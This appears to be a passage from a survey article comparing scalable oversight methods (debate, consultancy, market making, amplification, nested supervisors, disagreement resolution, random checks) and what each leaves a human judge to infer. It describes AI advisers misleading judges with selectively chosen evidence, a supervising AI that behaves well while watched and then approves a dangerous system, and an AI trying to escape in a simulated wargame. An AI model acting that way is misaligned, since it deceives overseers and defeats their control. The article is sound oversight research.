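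Under the proof's formula, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers, even when the conclusion depends as little on each step as the theorem allows. This is because the protocol still has to detect an error of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A practical version would have to accept much larger errors.

Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. It also gives only an estimate, so the protocol must tolerate small differences between the average and Alice's probabilities. This tolerance lets her win honestly with Alaska while favouring one airline.

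Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent bias in Alice's probabilities as well as a single error. The protocol would average the differences over many recent steps, so that random errors mostly cancelled out and the bias remained. With 100 steps, it could detect a bias about a tenth as large as with one. The judge wouldn't have to work out Alice's motives, but the protocol would need human answers for every step in the average.

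## How much strategic reasoning other oversight methods require

Other scalable oversight methods differ from debate in who speaks to the human overseer and what the speakers gain, so they also differ in what the overseer has to work out about the speakers. Several require less strategic reasoning than debate, but only because they rely on assumptions that debate doesn't.

### One adviser without an opponent

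In consultancy, the person has to correct for whatever the consultant left out, because there is no opponent to expose it.

Suppose a good hotel gets positive reviews from 80% of its guests and a bad one from 40%, and the judge thinks both kinds are equally likely. Bob shows the judge three positive reviews. If they were a random sample, the chance that the hotel is good would rise from 50% to 89%. If he chose them from ten reviews because they were positive, it should rise only to 55%, because even a bad hotel would have at least three positive reviews out of ten 83% of the time. A judge who takes the reviews at face value and one who accounts for Bob's incentives therefore end up 34 percentage points apart. In a debate, Alice could show the judge the other seven reviews.

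The judge could ask Bob about the other seven, but Bob chooses how to answer. In a small test with an AI judge, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* measured how much more a system gained by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. This advantage was smaller in consultancy than in both other conditions, where the judge either answered without help or read one argument and couldn't ask questions. The questions may have given the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. Human judges have usually been less accurate after consultancy than after debate.

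### Predicting the person's final view

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a variant of debate in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*. It uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the training works like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the person will say yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to change that estimate as much as possible.
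3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and answers the question.
6. Training rewards the predictor for estimates close to the person's answer, and the adversary for the size of each change.

Developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The name comes from prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome and the price reflects its probability. Here, a stable price would mean that no further argument could change the person's mind.

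Suppose the question is whether Bali is a better destination than Alaska. An untrained predictor might start at 80%, fall to 20% after the passport objection, and return to 75% after the adversary mentions the expedited service. The adversary gets a reward both times, even though its second argument undoes its first. The person reads both arguments and settles on 75%. After enough training, the predictor should predict 75% from the start and barely change after the passport objection, because its prediction already accounts for the reply.

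The predictor therefore has to estimate what the adversary will say and how the person will react, and the person doesn't have to think about either model's plans. But the person still reads arguments that the adversary chose for their effect. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) points out that market making, like debate, sometimes rewards misleading arguments. The person can safely take these at face value only if the adversary later corrects them. The adversary often has a reason to do so, since a correction moves the predictor's estimate again.

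A commenter on Hubinger's post described a case in which the correction never happens. A person must estimate how many coins in a large set show heads, but sees only the coins that the adversary reveals. The person counts the revealed heads and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads. With 100 coins and ten turns, the final estimate must be between 45 and 55, even if 70 coins show heads. Each revealed head raises the estimate by half a coin and each revealed tail lowers it by half a coin, so the adversary gains as much by revealing tails as heads. A person who considered the adversary's incentives would stop treating the revealed coins as a random sample, but still couldn't work out the total.

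The commenter also argued that market making can settle fewer questions than debate can with a transcript of the same length, roughly those in NP rather than PSPACE. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two. A debate can narrow the dispute to a single number in about ten steps. In market making, the adversary has to show all 1,023 additions, because the person has no reason to believe a claimed total for half the list.

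Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own totals for the two halves, leaving the person to check only that they add up. The person would then be trusting answers from the predictor that nobody had checked. The commenter worried about circular support, in which the predictor's claim that 8 − 5 = 2 rests on its claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. Hubinger thought that, in theory, the person could avoid this by accepting only arguments that lead to smaller questions. The commenter doubted that people could do so in practice.

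Market making also needs a short-sighted adversary that optimizes only for the next change in the estimate. An adversary that planned ahead could earn more reward by releasing a strong argument in small pieces. Hubinger suspects that developers could check for planning within a debate-like exchange more easily than for planning across many debates. Even with a short-sighted adversary, a stable estimate isn't necessarily correct. Another commenter noted that an argument that made the person stop reading would also produce a stable estimate.

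Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version of Hubinger's proposal with language models. For up to ten rounds, one model stated a belief and a copy of it argued for a change. Average changes in accuracy by model family ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 10, depending on the benchmark. But the first model reported its own belief instead of predicting a person's, so the test left out the anticipation that distinguishes the proposal. The test also assumed that both models acted in good faith. Its loose stopping rule treated a belief as settled if the last three estimates were within 0.2 of each other, so a model could change its answer by moving from 0.42 to 0.50 to 0.60 and still count as settled.

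### Dividing a question among helpers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) introduced iterated amplification, which has no adversary. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next, harder set of questions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the combined answer as an approximation of the correct one.

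To choose a holiday, the person might ask one copy how long it takes to get a passport, another what the weather is like in January, and a third what the flights cost. None of the copies gains by steering the person towards a particular destination. If training has worked as intended, the person can accept all three answers and only has to work out how to combine them, so the inference depth is zero.

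This depends on the helpers being right, and their mistakes can accumulate. Suppose each question splits into three, and the combined answer is right only if all three smaller answers are. With helpers that are right 99% of the time, the combined answer is right 97% of the time. If the model learns to answer with that accuracy and becomes the helper for the next round, accuracy falls to 91% in that round and 76% in the one after.

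The division into subquestions can also be circular. In an example from the discussion of Hubinger's post, someone working out 100 + 100 asks a helper for 2 × 100. That helper asks a second helper for 100 + 100, and the second helper answers 150. Each sees only their own question, so nobody notices the loop. A debater could point it out if the whole loop fit in the transcript.

The closest evidence from people comes from a related task, judging an argument one step at a time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Judging the steps is still hard even when judges don't need to think about motives.

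### A chain of supervisors

In nested oversight, people use a trusted AI system to supervise a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, they trust the stronger system and use it to supervise the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a supervisor faced systems trying to defeat it, and measured how each side's skill changed with its general ability.

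They expressed skill as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The supervisor's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating)/400))

so a supervisor rated 400 points below its opponent in a particular game wins about one time in 11. The table gives the estimated success of the best chain when the final system is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, which isn't the same as a 400-point gap in the game itself.

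| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in debate, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in the main debate test, and stronger debaters were no better at fooling the judges.

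Adding supervisors makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. With the settings from one of the paper's illustrations, the formula gives a single supervisor a 15% chance of success. With two steps, each would succeed 43% of the time, so both would succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, each would succeed 55% of the time, and the whole chain would succeed 16% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated their success rates from single games and never ran a chain, so the estimates don't account for one failure making the next more likely.

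A longer chain of supervisors does not require anyone to reason through more levels of nested beliefs. If a person supervises system A, A supervises B and B supervises C, the person only has to judge A. Nobody has to work out what A thinks B thinks C is planning. But a single link in the chain may involve several nested beliefs. In one game of Mafia, for example, a model playing an innocent villager described how it would act if it were guilty and under suspicion, then realised that it was already acting that way.

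The person does need a reason to believe that A will supervise B honestly. A might behave well while people are watching and then approve a dangerous B. A longer chain wouldn't fix this, because everything after A depends on A's verdict.

### Systems that try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between debaters with a search for agreement. Two models start with different answers. In each of up to five turns, they look for the crux, the specific point that explains their disagreement, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

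The researchers used expert-level questions that exactly one of the two advisers answered correctly. The percentages below are averages over three question sets and two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after separate advice from both | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
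| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judges and questions. It still did slightly worse overall than taking the better adviser's answer, and for the first pair it did worse than separate advice. In a further test with the first pair, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

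The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had very little to do. The advisers reached agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their answer on 605 of those. When both advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never corrected them.

An agreement is also weaker evidence if one adviser gives in easily. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer 86% of the time, and in 36% of all its decisions it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A person reading the discussion would need to know this to judge how much weight to give the agreement, which requires reasoning about the speakers, though not about their incentives.

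Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they didn't train models with the method. Training on the verdicts of a judge who accepts nearly everything the two models agree on would reward them for agreeing on anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* makes a similar point with an imaginary judge who believes whatever an AI system says. Such a judge would be very accurate with today's mostly truthful models but would provide no oversight.

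### Checks that the AI system can't choose

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach and assume that the AI system may say anything to get a false claim accepted. The person carries out a series of checks instead of weighing the system's arguments, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. The researchers model this method on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover.

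Their example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, a correctly performed check has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a failure. The system can't influence the draw, so the organiser doesn't need to ask why it highlighted one session and not another.

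The guarantee depends on two numbers. One is *q*, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and the other is *c*, the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. Assuming the worst about the person's mistakes, a false claim passes one check with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

and passes *n* such checks with at most that probability to the power *n*. With 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, each one lets a false claim through up to 99.1% of the time, and it takes 332 passes to bring the risk below 5%.

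More checks also give the organiser more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. At 90% reliability, the method offers practically no guarantee that a conflict-free schedule would pass all 332 checks. Even an organiser who was 99.9% reliable would need 299 checks and would be guaranteed only a 74% chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule, assuming that the AI system always supplied the right records.

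The results improve when each check is more likely to expose an error. In another example, a person checks whether a system multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who redid the whole calculation would get it right 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong result. Five short random tests, each catching a wrong result at least half the time, reduce that risk to 3.3%, and a correct result would still pass at least 91% of the time. These reliability figures are illustrative, not measurements of people.

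The organiser can still use some checks to follow up anything suspicious without weakening the guarantee from the random checks, as long as a fixed share of all checks remains random. If half are random, the organiser needs about twice as many passes. The AI system may still be able to influence the result in one way, by presenting accurate records so confusingly that the person makes more mistakes. The value of *c* has to allow for this.

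The study had no human participants and instead used simulations in which one language model defended a deliberately wrong answer and a smaller one questioned it. The smaller model accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 of 198 when the first model was told it was facing a smaller model. The difference could easily be due to chance. The simulations didn't use random checks with known error rates, so they don't test the guarantee. For a question such as whether Bali is the better holiday, nobody could write the complete list of requirements that the method needs.

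### What each method leaves to the person

The table pairs each assumption with what a person would have to work out if it failed or held only partly. Debate and consultancy are the only methods here that researchers have tested directly with human judges.

| Method | Inference left to the person | Assumption that replaces it | Evidence from human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Why each side chose its evidence, and what an unanswered claim implies | The opponent can find and prove whatever the other side hides or gets wrong | Several experiments, with accuracy from about 52% to 88% |
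| Consultancy | What the consultant left out | None, unless the consultant is honest | Several experiments, usually with lower accuracy than debate |
| Market making | How the adversary selected its arguments | The adversary is short-sighted, and corrects every misleading argument in the space available | None known |
| Iterated amplification | Whether the helpers' answers are reliable | The helpers are right, and each question is simpler than the last | Only related experiments on judging single steps, with unreliable combined verdicts |
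| Nested oversight | Whether the first system will supervise the next one honestly | Each system stays trustworthy when it becomes a supervisor | None known |
| Disagreement resolution | Whether the evidence produced the agreement or one side gave in | Both systems want the right answer | None known |
| Human–AI interactive proof | Whether the system is making the checks harder to perform | Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, and the person's error rate has a known limit | None known |
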